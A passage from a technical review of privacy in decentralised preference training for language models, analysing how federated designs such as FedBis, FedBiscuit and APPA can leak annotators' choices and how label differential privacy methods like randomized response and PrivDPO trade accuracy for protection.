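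The proof takes Δ_r as given, but it is hard to know for a real reward model. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) gives some idea of a choice's average effect. In its experiments on Anthropic's dialogue data, swapping a random 16% of the labels halved the average lead of preferred responses in one reward model, while another required 33%. One choice in such a dataset must therefore change the average very little. But Δ_r is a maximum over all prompts and responses, and a choice might have a much larger effect on the exact comparison the model trained on.

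Every answer also uses up some of the privacy budget. If a thousand selections each have ε = 0.05, simple addition gives a total of 50, which is practically no protection. Jain and colleagues used that total when they tested repeated queries with a second method, which accepts or rejects candidates one at a time. Counting only the budget actually used let the service answer about three times as many queries, but it didn't strengthen the total guarantee.

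The noise can have little effect on answer quality, because strict selection also picks candidates whose scores are too high by mistake. With 4,096 candidates per school maths problem and a weak reward model, ordinary best-of-N lowered a small language model's accuracy by 5.2%, while PrivBoN raised it by 0.3%. With a better reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 7.6% and PrivBoN by 6.9%.

No one seems to have published an attack that measures how well annotators' choices can be recovered from a reward model itself. One difficulty is that the model's scoring layer doesn't exist before preference training, so the attacker has no earlier version of it to compare with and might have to train a substitute on other people's comparisons. *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (2025) describes a label inference test that is a possible starting point. The test runs after training, without planting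 or withholding any records, and converts the attacker's success into a lower bound on the privacy loss. A company could try it on a reward model it has already trained.

### One model against the whole sequence

The final weights are the starting weights plus the changes from every round:

w_T = w_0 + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T

An attacker who has w_0 and all the updates can learn at least as much as an outsider who has only the final model, and usually more. The attacker can add the updates to w_0 to get the final model, then attack it in any way the outsider could. The outsider can't recover the updates from the final model, because many different sequences have the same sum.

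When a reward head with 4,096 weights is trained on a frozen language model, one phone's update after 40 comparisons gives the server 4,096 equations for 40 unknown coefficients. The finished head gives an outsider only 4,096 equations for perhaps 160,000 unknown coefficients, one for each comparison in the project. If the whole language model is trained, there are more weights than comparisons, so the number of equations no longer rules out recovery. But the vectors in those equations change throughout training, and the outsider doesn't know which weights the phones used to compute them.

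Publishing intermediate checkpoints lets outsiders subtract each one from the next, as participants already can, which narrows the gap between the two groups. Jiang and colleagues' guarantee covers this case because it applies to the full record of randomised gradients, and therefore to every checkpoint computed from them.

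## What decentralised preference training sends, and what the choices reveal

Most of the attacks described so far start from a gradient or from changed weights. Researchers have proposed several ways to train on preferences without collecting them, and in some of these the device sends only scores or a single bit. These small messages save bandwidth but can still reveal the annotator's choice, which is itself only one bit.

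### A trained selector

Wu and colleagues propose FedBis, which replaces the reward model with a selector, a language model that reads a prompt and two responses and outputs "A" or "B". Each phone trains the selector on its owner's comparisons and uploads the weights, which the server averages. The server then generates pairs of responses to its own prompts, uses the trained selector to choose between them, and trains the chatbot on these artificial comparisons with DPO.

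The indirect method produced better summaries in a test on Reddit posts. An automated judge preferred the trained chatbot's summaries to human ones in 86.7% of cases, compared with 49.0% when DPO was run directly on the phones and 67.3% for the untrained chatbot.

The phones train on every comparison twice, once in each order, so that the selector doesn't learn to favour a position. This also defeats attacks that count labels, because half the labels are always "A". The link between text and choice remains, however. Let s(A, B) be the selector's log-odds that the response shown first is better, and let z be 1 if the person chose A. The two orders together give

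gradient = (σ(s(A, B)) − z) · ∇s(A, B) + (σ(s(B, A)) − 1 + z) · ∇s(B, A)

Changing z from 0 to 1 adds ∇s(B, A) − ∇s(A, B) to the gradient. These two terms are equal for a constant in the output layer that favours "A" regardless of the input, so that constant's gradient does not depend on the choice. They generally differ for the other weights, so a server that knows the texts can compute the difference and recover the choice. If the selector is perfectly consistent, s(B, A) equals −s(A, B) and the gradient becomes 2(σ(s) − z) · ∇s, with s = s(A, B). The server can then read the sign as easily as with one order, and the gradient is twice as long.

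FedBis is meant for prompts that people type into a model on their own phone, so the server would first have to reconstruct the text. Training on both response orders makes that harder. A comparison with a 100-token prompt and two 400-token responses produces up to 1,700 different token vectors instead of 900, which reaches DAGER's limit sooner. The phones also train only adapters, which lowers the limit further.

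Wu and colleagues write in their ethics statement that "robust privacy measures" stop other participants from inferring anything about a user's data. But their algorithm adds no noise and sends each phone's selector to the server separately. In their experiments, they measure the quality of the chatbot's answers, not leakage.

### Losses that place a person in a group

An extended version, FedBiscuit, trains three or five selectors for people with different tastes. Periodically, the server sends all of them to every phone. Each phone measures each selector's average loss on comparisons it has set aside and reports the results to the server. The server assigns each phone to the selector with the lowest loss, then moves some phones to other groups to keep the groups the same size.

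Anyone who sees these losses can infer a person's leaning without recovering any text. If one selector has come to favour cautious medical advice and another blunt advice, a phone's losses show which of the two its owner's choices resemble. It is unclear how much the groups would reveal about real people. For their question-answering test, Wu and colleagues created 200 users by dividing Reddit data unevenly across 18 subject areas, and counted the answer with more likes as the preferred one. Groups formed from such data may reflect subject areas more than personal taste.

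A server that knows the set-aside texts could learn much more. Flipping a choice changes the loss on that comparison by exactly the selector's lead d, because −log σ(−d) + log σ(d) = d. Suppose a phone has set aside two comparisons, and a selector favours A by 2 points in the first and 0.4 in the second, whichever order it sees them in.

| Choices | Average loss |
|---|---|
| A, A | 0.32 |
| A, B | 0.52 |
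| B, A | 1.32 |
| B, B | 1.52 |

The single number the phone reports is enough to work out both choices. With dozens of comparisons, many patterns of choices would give nearly the same average, although each extra selector adds another equation the choices must satisfy.

The usual protections, secure aggregation and gradient noise, don't cover the losses the phone reports. The server needs the individual losses to form the groups, so secure aggregation can't hide them. Gradient noise doesn't protect them because the phone computes them on comparisons it keeps out of training.

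### Scores from a local model

The reward model can also stay on the device. *Replacing Parameters with Preferences* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for models that answer questions about images. Each participant trains a private reward model, and the server sends it candidate answers and gets scores back. The server chooses which participants to query using a router, a small network that the participants train together by sending updates.

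The router's updates contain no information about the choices. For both responses in a comparison, the router learns to predict which participant holds that comparison, so swapping the preferred and rejected responses leaves the loss unchanged. This follows from the loss formula, though Lu and colleagues don't point it out. The updates still depend on the images and the text.

This is the only design discussed here with published attack tests, and neither of the two tests tried to recover an annotator's choice. Lu and colleagues tried membership inference from the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, and the AUC stayed between 0.487 and 0.514, where guessing gives 0.5. They also tried to reconstruct images from the router's updates. The best result had a structural similarity of 0.031 to the original, where 1 means identical.

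The scores could still expose a participant's preference. If the server sends both answers to the sleep question to someone's private reward model, it can see which scores higher. The private model learned from that participant alone, so its scores reflect their preferences, not the majority's, even on comparisons it never saw. Membership inference would fail in that case because the server's guesses would be equally good for training and held-out comparisons.

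In the experiments, the router and the reward model it selected ranked 69.8% of test pairs correctly. The participants were subtasks of a benchmark, and the preferred response was usually the right answer to a multiple-choice question, so this accuracy measures visual skill rather than anyone's taste.

*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) applies a similar idea to whole groups, such as countries or American religious and income groups. The server's model predicts how people would answer a survey question. Each group compares the prediction with an estimate of its own members' answers and returns a reward between 0 and 1. The server gives more weight to groups with low past rewards, which improved results for the worst-served group by up to 28% over plain averaging.

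A reward of this kind can reveal the group's opinion. For a question with two options, one of the measures used is 1 minus the difference between the predicted and estimated shares. If the server predicts that nobody will answer yes and receives a reward of 0.7, the group's estimated share of yes answers is 30%. This matters little for a country, because polling organisations publish such figures and they reveal little about any one citizen, but it would matter for a household.

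Srewa and colleagues say their method preserves the privacy guarantees of federated training, but keeping data local provides no formal guarantee by itself. The groups had also sent model updates earlier, to train the network that estimates their answers.

### Shared weights and private adapters

Jiang and Sarkar (2026), in *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters*, keep a different part on the device, a private adapter. Each participant runs DPO on the adapter and a shared language model at the same time, then uploads the change in the shared model. The adapter is meant to capture what is specific to that person. Jiang and Sarkar argue that this gives a "stronger privacy boundary" than uploading adapters, which may encode a user's behaviour and style.

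They prove that once an adapter has fully converged, the shared model's gradient has no component in the directions the adapter can express. In their experiments, though, the adapters have rank 8 and attach to six attention matrices of 768 by 2,304 weights in DistilGPT-2, a small language model. Each adapter therefore covers only 24,512 of the 1.77 million dimensions in its matrix, or 1.4%. Gradients may concentrate in those directions, so the adapter could absorb more than 1.4% of the signal. But the six matrices hold only 13% of the model's weights, and the phone uploads the full change to the other 87%.

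The private adapter makes the attack somewhat harder, because the server doesn't know the adapter's weights and so can't compute the preference axis exactly. This doesn't apply at the first step, when the adapter is still zero and the gradient is the same as in ordinary federated DPO. The experiments also used a version of Adam, so a server would have to simulate the training instead of solving linear equations. Jiang and Sarkar measured convergence and accuracy but did not attack the uploads.

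### One bit per round

Wang, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *Efficient Federated RLHF via Zeroth-Order Policy Optimization*, use no gradients. The server sends out a random list of plus and minus signs, one for each weight. Each participant nudges its assigned block of weights in the direction of the signs. A local panel of judges compares the original and nudged models' behaviour, and the participant broadcasts the majority's verdict as a single bit. Everyone then moves that block in the direction the panel preferred.

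Such a message contains no gradient, so gradient inversion can't recover anything from it. But if the panel has only one person, the message is that person's choice, sent openly to the server and every other participant. Individual votes are hard to infer when the panel is large. With 100 judges who vote independently and are evenly divided, a guess that a given judge sided with the announced result is right about 54% of the time.

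The bit also reveals less than an ordinary preference label, because it compares two versions of a model on samples of their behaviour, and those samples stay with the participant. Wang, Zhang and Ying present the method as a way to save memory and bandwidth, and their experiments do not test privacy.

### Research prototypes

All six designs are research prototypes, and none of the papers reports a live system with real users.

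| Design | What leaves the device | Participants in the tests | Evidence of privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedBis | Selector weights | Records of 53 paid raters; 200 simulated users | Assumed |
| FedBiscuit | Selector weights and losses | The same | Assumed |
| Local reward models with a router | Router weights and scores | 2 to 4 simulated participants | Two attacks, neither aimed at choices |
| APPA | One reward per answer | Countries and US groups in survey data | Assumed |
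| DPO with private adapters | Change in the shared model | 5 simulated participants with 120 comparisons each | Assumed |
| Zeroth-order training | One bit per round | 1 to 15 simulated robots' panels of 100 simulated judges | None offered |

Yang, Kou and colleagues (2026) surveyed the research literature up to the end of September 2026 in *Federated Agent Optimization*. They name the labels and outcomes of individual cases as the main information that shared reward and preference models can leak. Their survey covers papers, not products, so a company could be running such a system without having published it. *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?* (2025) measured leakage from language models trained with federated learning, but left preference training for later work.

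### How much a choice says about a person

No published experiment seems to have measured how accurately a person's choices between chatbot responses predict their politics, religion or gender, so it is unclear how well an attacker who recovered those choices could infer these traits.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) provides data for such an experiment by linking people's ratings of chatbot responses to their profiles. According to *PEARL* (2026), 1,500 participants rated responses from 21 language models on a scale of 1 to 100. A sample profile in *Drift* (2025) lists age, gender, education, employment, marital status, religion and ethnicity. A researcher could turn the ratings into choices, train a classifier on some participants, and test it on the rest. Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's dialogue data are less suitable because they have no lasting user identifiers.

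A negative result on PRISM would be hard to interpret because the dataset has few choices per person. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) had a median of 15 held-out pairs per person from PRISM, compared with 225 pairs per person in a selection from Community Alignment, a newer dataset.

The number of choices matters because weak signals add up. Imagine two equally large political camps and a set of value-laden prompts on which 60% of one camp and 40% of the other choose A. On questions of style, the split is 51% to 49%. An attacker who assigns each person to the camp that most of their choices point to would be right this often, if the choices are independent:

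| Choices | Value-laden prompts | The same, with a quarter of choices misread | Style prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 55% | 51% |
| 15 | 79% | 65% | 53% |
| 225 | 99.9% | 93% | 62% |

These figures are only an illustration, and one person's real choices overlap in what they reveal. But they suggest that when a quarter of the choices are misread, someone who made a few is far better protected than someone who made hundreds. This is also why a person's choices count together against a privacy budget.

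The base rate also matters. If one camp makes up only 10% of the population, an attacker who always guesses the larger camp is right 90% of the time. A single choice typical of the minority raises the chance that someone belongs to it from 10% to about 14%, so the attacker would still guess the majority.

### Value-laden prompts and everything else

Even when a prompt is about religion or politics, an annotator's choice can reveal their views only if the two responses express different values. If both answers to a question about abortion list the same arguments on each side, choosing one may show only that the annotator prefers shorter paragraphs.

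*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) used PRISM to test whether four training methods could learn preferences for traditional or secular values, and for survival or self-expression values. The methods struggled, which the paper attributes to the responses being too similar. An attacker looking for those values in the same choices would presumably struggle too, though the paper doesn't test any attacks. Responses written to differ in values would improve the training data, but each choice would also reveal more about the annotator's values.

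People's choices may also not match their profiles. *Drift* points out that the persona someone describes in PRISM is not guaranteed to be the one behind their ratings. A person who identifies as Christian may rate answers about taxes, or even about religion, mainly on clarity.

If one program works and the other doesn't, choosing the broken one suggests inexperience or haste, which might interest an employer more than an advertiser. Instructions also make choices less revealing of a rater's own taste. The people who judged the Reddit summaries met from time to time to agree on their standards, so their choices partly reflect those standards.

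A prompt that someone typed themselves may still reveal more about them than their choice does. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* notes that prompts in Anthropic's data can resemble real questions about health, legal trouble or money.

### Attacks on personal traits in other models

In the Preference Profiling Attack, "preference" means the class that occurs most often in a user's training data, such as the most common expression in their selfies, so the attack does not fill the gap. *PPA* (2022), which appeared at a security conference in 2023, tries to find this class by measuring how sensitive the user's model is to each one. It identified the most common class correctly 90% of the time on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 98% of the time on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs. Each dataset has ten classes, so random guessing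 would be right 10% of the time.

A reward model has no output for each class, so the attack doesn't apply directly. The closest equivalent would be inferring the main subject of a person's prompts, which would reveal an interest or a worry but not which answers they preferred.

Diana, Marfoq and colleagues (2025) do recover personal traits in *Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks*. Their participants train a model to predict income or medical costs from facts about individuals. The attacker knows the true income or cost and all the facts except one, such as gender. The attacker obtains a model that fits the participant's data closely, then tries both values of the missing fact and keeps the one that gives the smaller prediction error.

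For a linear model and a fact coded as 0 or 1, they prove that the attack's accuracy is at least

1 − 4E / θ²

where E is the model's mean squared error on that participant's data and θ is the weight it gives to the missing fact. The attacker gets a record wrong only if the model's error on it is at least half of θ, and a low average error leaves room for few such records. With E = 0.1 and θ = 2, at least 90% of the guesses are right.

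The table shows the measured accuracy with small neural networks. The malicious server attacked for 50 extra rounds.

| Data | Missing fact | Earlier attack, curious server | New attack, curious server | New attack, malicious server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, Louisiana | Gender | 60.4% | 75.3% | 94.3% |
| Income, all regions | Gender | 55.0% | 55.8% | 78.1% |
| Medical costs | Smoking | 87.3% | 95.9% | 96.8% |

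Guessing gender at random is right about half the time, so a curious server learned little from the data for all regions. In the Louisiana test, the researchers divided the records in a way that tied gender more closely to income within each participant's data, which made the attack easier. The smoking results look the most impressive but are the hardest to judge, because Diana and colleagues don't report how many people smoked. If four in five people didn't smoke, always guessing "non-smoker" would be right 80% of the time.

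These percentages don't apply to preference data. Gender was an input to the model in these experiments, but a comparison has no field for it, so an attacker would have to infer it from the choices or the text. Preference training also resembles classification more than regression. In preliminary tests on classification, Diana and colleagues found that the older, gradient-based attacks seemed to work better than their own.

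The malicious server's method is easier to apply to FedBis. The server sends a participant a model built from that participant's own last update instead of the average, so training gradually fits their data alone. In FedBis, this would produce a selector that predicts one person's choices. The server could then run it on any comparison, including political ones the person never judged. Nobody has tested how accurate those predictions would be after a few dozen choices. In the income data, participants with fewer records were more exposed, because a model overfits a small dataset more easily. Most annotators would have far fewer records than those participants.

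Each update usually reaches the server from a known account or device, which identifies the person and lets the server link their choices across rounds. An outsider with an anonymous list of choices could conceivably identify the person too, since twenty independent, evenly split choices have more than a million possible patterns. But the outsider would need a second, named record of the same person judging the same pairs.

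## Hiding only the choice: label differential privacy and its cost

Every attack on a known comparison recovers the choice that the phone trained on. If the phone sometimes trains on the opposite of what its owner tapped, the server can recover that choice perfectly and still be unsure what the person preferred. This is randomized response, a survey technique that Stanley Warner published in 1965 to counter evasive answers.

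### Flipping some of the choices

The phone keeps each choice with probability

p = e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

and otherwise records the other response, which happens with probability q = 1 / (e^ε + 1). Someone who chose the sedative has "sedative" on record with probability p, and someone who chose sleep hygiene has it with probability q. The first probability is e^ε times the second, the largest ratio that label DP allows.

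Jiang and colleagues showed that, under label differential privacy, an attacker's odds on a choice can change by a factor of at most e^ε. At ε = 1, an attacker who starts out 80% sure (odds of 4 to 1) can become at most 92% sure (10.9 to 1).

| ε | Choices kept | Limit for an even guess | Limit for an 80% guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 62% | 87% |
| 1 | 73% | 73% | 92% |
| 2 | 88% | 88% | 97% |
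| 4 | 98% | 98% | 99.5% |

The second and third columns are the same because an attacker with no prior opinion can do no better than believe the recorded choice.

Suppose the server's operator expects 80% of people to prefer the sleep-hygiene answer, and one phone's gradient indicates that its user chose the sedative. At ε = 1, the operator's confidence that this person chose sleep hygiene drops from 80% to 60%. Sleep hygiene is still the more likely choice, so the person can plausibly deny having picked the sedative. The privacy budget ε does not affect the original 80% estimate, which the operator may have learned from other people's choices.

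The protection covers everything the phone computes from the recorded choice, including updates from several local steps, adapter updates, and the losses that phones report in FedBiscuit. It fails if any other part of training uses the true choice. The usual fine-tuning on preferred responses alone would use it, so Jiang and colleagues' private runs fine-tune on both responses equally.

### How flipping distorts training

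If A beats B with probability P and each label is flipped with probability q, A wins in the flipped data with probability q + (1 − 2q)P. A lead of two points corresponds to P = 88%. At ε = 1, flipping lowers this to 68%, a lead of only 0.74. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because the model learns the wrong lead more precisely.

Flipping labels also limits how large a lead the model can learn. Even if every annotator prefers A, A wins only a share p of the recorded comparisons, which corresponds to a lead of ε. A model that fits the flipped data at ε = 0.5 therefore gives no response a lead of more than 0.5. Flipping also multiplies small leads by about 1 − 2q, which is 0.24 at ε = 0.5 and 0.46 at ε = 1.

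Flipping preserves the order of the scores, since a response that most annotators prefer still wins most of the recorded comparisons. With enough data, flipping might hardly affect reward accuracy. But it also shrinks the scores, and their size matters later, when a chatbot is trained to balance the reward against a penalty for drifting from its reference model. Smaller scores count for less against that penalty.

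### A loss that corrects for the flips

The phone or server knows the flip rate, so it can correct for it on average. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, use the loss

corrected loss = [(1 − q) · loss(recorded) − q · loss(opposite)] / (1 − 2q)

At ε = 1, this is 1.58 times the loss for the recorded choice minus 0.58 times the loss for the opposite one.

To see why the correction works, let L be the loss for the true choice and M the loss for the opposite choice. With probability 1 − q, the phone keeps the choice and the corrected loss is [(1 − q)L − qM] / (1 − 2q). With probability q, it flips the choice, which swaps L and M in the formula. When the two cases are averaged, the M terms cancel, leaving L times [(1 − q)² − q²] / (1 − 2q). The numerator equals 1 − 2q, so the average is L, the loss for the true choice.

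The corrected loss adds variance because it pushes the model harder than the ordinary loss toward the recorded choice, which is the wrong direction when that choice was flipped. Under Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan's error bounds, training on flipped choices needs about 1 / (1 − 2q)² times as many comparisons for the same result. The last column applies this factor to the 161,000 comparisons in Anthropic's dialogue data.

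| ε | Comparisons needed | 161,000 flipped comparisons are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.7 times as many | 9,700 |
| 1 | 4.7 times as many | 34,000 |
| 2 | 1.7 times as many | 93,000 |
| 4 | 1.08 times as many | 150,000 |

The bounds assume a simplified language model in which only the last layer learns. They also assume that the starting data cover the model's features well. These figures are therefore a rough guide for a full model.

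Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan studied annotation errors rather than privacy, but their experiment flips choices in the same way. They trained GPT-2 Large on 10,000 comparisons to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier scored the continuations from 0 to 1. They flipped 40% of the choices, which corresponds to ε = 0.4.

| Training | DPO | Reward model, then PPO |
|---|---|---|
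| True choices | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Flipped choices, ordinary loss | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Flipped choices, conservative loss | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Flipped choices, corrected loss | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The conservative loss, which some practitioners use for noisy data, adds the second term where the corrected loss subtracts it. This makes the model's predictions less confident and strengthens the bias. The conservative loss did worse than no correction under DPO, though it helped with PPO. The near-complete recovery in the last row is probably a best case, because the task is easy and a sentiment classifier labels far more consistently than a group of people.

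### PrivDPO's two coefficients

Jiang and colleagues arrived at their method, PrivDPO, from the gradient. Let ψ be the probability that the model gives to the response the annotator rejected, and let v be the preference axis, here pointing from the rejected response to the chosen one. The ordinary DPO gradient is −ψ · v. PrivDPO replaces ψ with one of two values:

ψ + 1 / (e^ε − 1), with probability p

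ψ − 1 − 1 / (e^ε − 1), with probability q

Their average is ψ, so the gradient is correct on average. If the model scores both responses equally and ε is 1, the coefficient is 1.08 with probability 73% and −1.08 with probability 27%, which averages to 0.5. An attacker who computes v can see which value was drawn, but flipping the true choice only swaps the two probabilities, whose ratio is e^ε.

This turns out to be randomized response with the corrected loss. Let s be the lead of the response on record. The loss for the opposite choice exceeds the loss for the recorded one by s, and q / (1 − 2q) equals 1 / (e^ε − 1), so the corrected loss simplifies to −log σ(s) − s / (e^ε − 1). Its gradient is

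choice kept: −(ψ + 1 / (e^ε − 1)) · v

choice flipped: −(1 − ψ + 1 / (e^ε − 1)) · (−v) = −(ψ − 1 − 1 / (e^ε − 1)) · v

These are PrivDPO's two values, with the same probabilities. Jiang and colleagues write that removing the bias requires DPO's special structure and that simple post-processing of flipped choices is not enough. But the two lines above show that using a different loss on the flipped choices is enough. Their randomized-response baseline used the ordinary loss, so their comparison measures how much the correction helps and does not show that PrivDPO beats randomized response itself.

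The equivalence is useful for reward models, which PrivDPO's analysis doesn't cover. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan point out that their correction works for reward training and for other preference losses such as IPO, because it needs only the flip rate and the loss for each order of the two responses.

In the simplified formula, the term −s / (e^ε − 1) keeps falling as the lead grows, so the loss on a single recorded comparison has no minimum. A model large enough to fit every comparison separately could increase all the recorded leads without limit, including those from flipped choices. The correction therefore relies on many comparisons constraining the same weights, or on stopping training early.

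### Flipping once or in every pass

PrivDPO draws a new random value each time it processes a comparison. Jiang and colleagues train for a single pass through the data and note that the privacy budgets of several passes add up. After two passes at ε = 1, an attacker who sees that both values agree can go from 50% to 88% confidence about which response the annotator chose.

A phone can avoid this by randomly deciding once whether to flip each choice, storing the result and deleting the original. It can then make any number of passes for the same ε, because every later step uses only the stored choice. PrivDPO could do the same by reusing its first random draw, although the model may fit the flipped choices more closely with repeated passes.

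Copies of a record raise the same problem. In *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, Qi, Wang and Wang (2026) trained models with eight and nine billion weights to predict typical answers to the World Values Survey, a global survey on matters such as religion and gender roles. They tried three methods, including DP-SGD and randomized response, which keeps the true answer out of K possible answers with probability e^ε / (e^ε + K − 1). At most privacy budgets, randomized response gave the most accurate predictions.

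But their dataset contains twenty rewordings of each question, all with the same label, and they describe the flip as applying to each record. For a question with four answers at ε = 1, the true answer would appear on average about 9.5 times among the twenty copies and each wrong answer 3.5 times, so counting the labels would usually reveal the true one. The privacy budget for the underlying answer is therefore up to 20ε, but one flip per question, shared by all its rewordings, would have kept it at ε. The label was also the median answer of a group, so the experiment is less about hiding one person's opinion than the method's name suggests.

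### Accuracy on Anthropic's dialogues

Jiang and colleagues trained three small models on Anthropic's dialogue data and measured reward accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the model scores the preferred response higher.

| Method | ε | Pythia-2.8B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected flipping | 0.5 | 54.6% | 58.6% | 59.0% |
| PrivDPO | 0.5 | 56.9% | 59.4% | 61.1% |
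| Uncorrected flipping | 1 | 58.8% | 60.3% | 62.7% |
| PrivDPO | 1 | 59.8% | 63.6% | 64.9% |
| Ordinary DPO | none | 62.5% | 64.8% | 66.2% |

At ε = 1, label differential privacy lowered Qwen's accuracy by 1.2 points and Pythia's by 2.7. At ε = 0.5, it lowered accuracy by 5.1 to 5.6 points for all three models. That is a large drop on this dataset, where ordinary DPO is only 12 to 16 points better than random guessing. Part of the gap may come from differences in the earlier fine-tuning.

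Most of these figures come from a single random seed, so PrivDPO's lead of 0.8 points over uncorrected flipping on Qwen at ε = 0.5 is weak evidence on its own. But PrivDPO led in all eighteen such comparisons across three datasets, by 0.4 to 4.1 points, which is hard to attribute to chance.

The correction had a much larger effect on the average lead of the preferred response. The lead in the uncorrected runs was 24 to 26% of PrivDPO's at ε = 0.5 and 34 to 40% at ε = 1. Shrinkage by a factor of 1 − 2q would give 24% and 46%. Most of the difference looks like the distortion described above, which anyone who needs only the ranking of responses can ignore.

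Two other methods in the experiment, Duchi's and the piecewise mechanism, also give an unbiased coefficient. Both add more noise than necessary because they allow for any true value between −1 and 1, although a flip can only move it from ψ to ψ − 1. At ε = 1, Duchi's mechanism always outputs 2.16 or −2.16. On these dialogues, uncorrected flipping was more accurate than Duchi's mechanism in five cases out of six and more accurate than the piecewise mechanism in all six.

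Jiang and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 compare the models' answers at ε = 0.5. PrivDPO's answers won 58 to 70% of the time against those from uncorrected flipping, and 40 to 49% against those from ordinary DPO.

They then trained larger Qwen2.5 models at ε = 0.5:

| Model size | Uncorrected flipping | PrivDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | 58.6% | 59.4% |
| 7B | 58.9% | 63.2% |
| 14B | 59.1% | 65.6% |
| 32B | 55.5% | 65.2% |

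With PrivDPO, the 14B model ranked more pairs correctly than the 3B model did without privacy protection. The paper has no ordinary DPO runs at the larger sizes, so it is unclear how much the protection reduced accuracy there. With uncorrected flipping, accuracy dropped to 55.5% at 32B, which may be a real effect of scale or one unlucky run.

### Noise from each person or from a curator

Randomized response is a form of local DP. A company could instead collect the true choices and add noise once, during training. In *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023) work out how much accuracy each approach loses for a reward head with d weights on fixed features.

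Without privacy, n comparisons determine the weights up to an error of order √(d/n). If each person flips their own choices, the extra error is of order

(1 / (e^ε − 1)) · √(d/n)

With a trusted curator, the extra error is of order 1 / (εn), multiplied by a factor that depends on d. Collecting a hundred times as many comparisons would make this error a hundred times smaller, but would make the extra error from flipping labels individually only ten times smaller. In a large project, the error from the curator's noise therefore becomes negligible next to the ordinary error, while the extra error from individual flipping remains a fixed multiple of it.

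The difference arises because flipping adds noise to every comparison, while the curator adds a single random term, w · θ, to the total loss over the head's weights θ and then finds the minimum. The privacy proof requires finding the exact minimum of a well-behaved loss, or adding a little more noise if training stops just short of it, so it does not extend to a whole language model.

Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan prove that no other method can improve on this rate for individual flipping if the features and weights are bounded. For the curator, a gap that depends on d remains open. In their tests on 1,000 to 10,000 simulated comparisons, individual flipping gave the largest errors and training without privacy gave the smallest. A company that wants the curator's rate has to collect the true choices, which decentralised training was meant to avoid.

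*Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* examines how individual flipping affects the trained chatbot. It measures how far the chatbot falls short of the best possible one, counting both its reward and the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The paper proves that with n comparisons the shortfall is of order 1 / ((e^ε − 1)² n), and a matching lower bound shows that this is the best achievable rate. Doubling the number of comparisons therefore halves the shortfall. Earlier work that counted only the reward had a rate of 1 / ((e^ε − 1) √n), which requires four times as many comparisons to halve the shortfall.

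The paper also reports an experiment with an actual reward model, trained on about 38,800 flipped comparisons from Anthropic's data. The experiment accounts for the flips in the Bradley-Terry formula instead of using the corrected loss. Under this formula, the recorded choice is A with probability pσ(d) + qσ(−d), where d is again A's lead. The experiment then used PPO to train a Llama model with one billion weights against this reward model.

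| Training | ε | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | – | 53.8% |
| Flipped choices | 0.1 | 53.0% |
| Flipped choices | 0.5 | 55.4% |
| Flipped choices | 2 | 60.7% |
| Ordinary DPO | none | 70.4% |

By the effective sample size formula, 38,800 comparisons at ε = 0.1 are equivalent to about 97 without privacy noise, so it isn't surprising that the model learned nothing useful. At ε = 2, they are still equivalent to about 22,500. The remaining gap of almost ten points probably has other causes too, since the private runs used PPO with a deliberately cautious reward estimate and the paper includes no run of the same method without privacy.

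### Using the model's own guesses

At very small privacy budgets, a partly trained model may predict an annotator's choice more accurately than the randomized record does. *PROPS* (Teku, Tian and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains in stages. The two-stage version splits the comparisons into halves and trains a first model on the randomized choices from one half. This model then predicts the choices in the other half, and a maximum-likelihood rule combines each prediction with the randomized choice for the same pair. The final model trains on the combined labels. The stages use separate comparisons, so each choice goes through randomized response only once.

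If the two sources disagree, such a rule follows the one that is right more often. At ε = 0.1, the choice after random flipping is right 52.5% of the time, so even a weak model can improve on it. At ε = 1, it is right 73% of the time, while Jiang and colleagues' models agreed with Anthropic's annotators on only about 65% of pairs even without privacy. On data like these, a model's guess would be right more often than the randomly flipped choice only at an ε below about 0.6, unless the rule also uses the model's confidence in its guess for each pair.

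Teku and colleagues prove that the upper bound on PROPS's error is no worse than the bound for plain randomized response, and is better if the first model predicts choices well enough. In their tests on Pythia-1B and two sizes of GPT-2, the gains were largest at ε = 0.1, where PROPS won 2.5 times as often as plain randomized response with the best combination of model and dataset. These models are small by current standards. Jiang and colleagues object that PROPS uses part of the training data for ordinary fine-tuning, which its privacy guarantee for the choices does not cover.

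### Many choices by one person

Because randomized response protects each choice separately, the budgets of one person's k choices add up to kε. Teku and colleagues also give a finer total,

kε² + ε √(2k log(1/δ))

at the price of a small δ. For a hundred choices at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, the first method gives 10 and the second 5.8. At ε = 1 the total is 100 by simple addition, and the finer formula gives an even larger number.

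In the earlier example of two political camps, an attacker who saw a person's 225 true choices on value-laden prompts could identify their camp 99.9% of the time. If the phone randomly flips some of the choices, with ε = 1, the attacker is still right about 92% of the time. Accuracy falls to 77% at ε = 0.5 and 56% at ε = 0.1, but at ε = 0.1 the model needs 400 randomized comparisons to learn as much as it would from one true comparison.

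## Hiding the whole comparison or the whole person: noisy gradients and their cost

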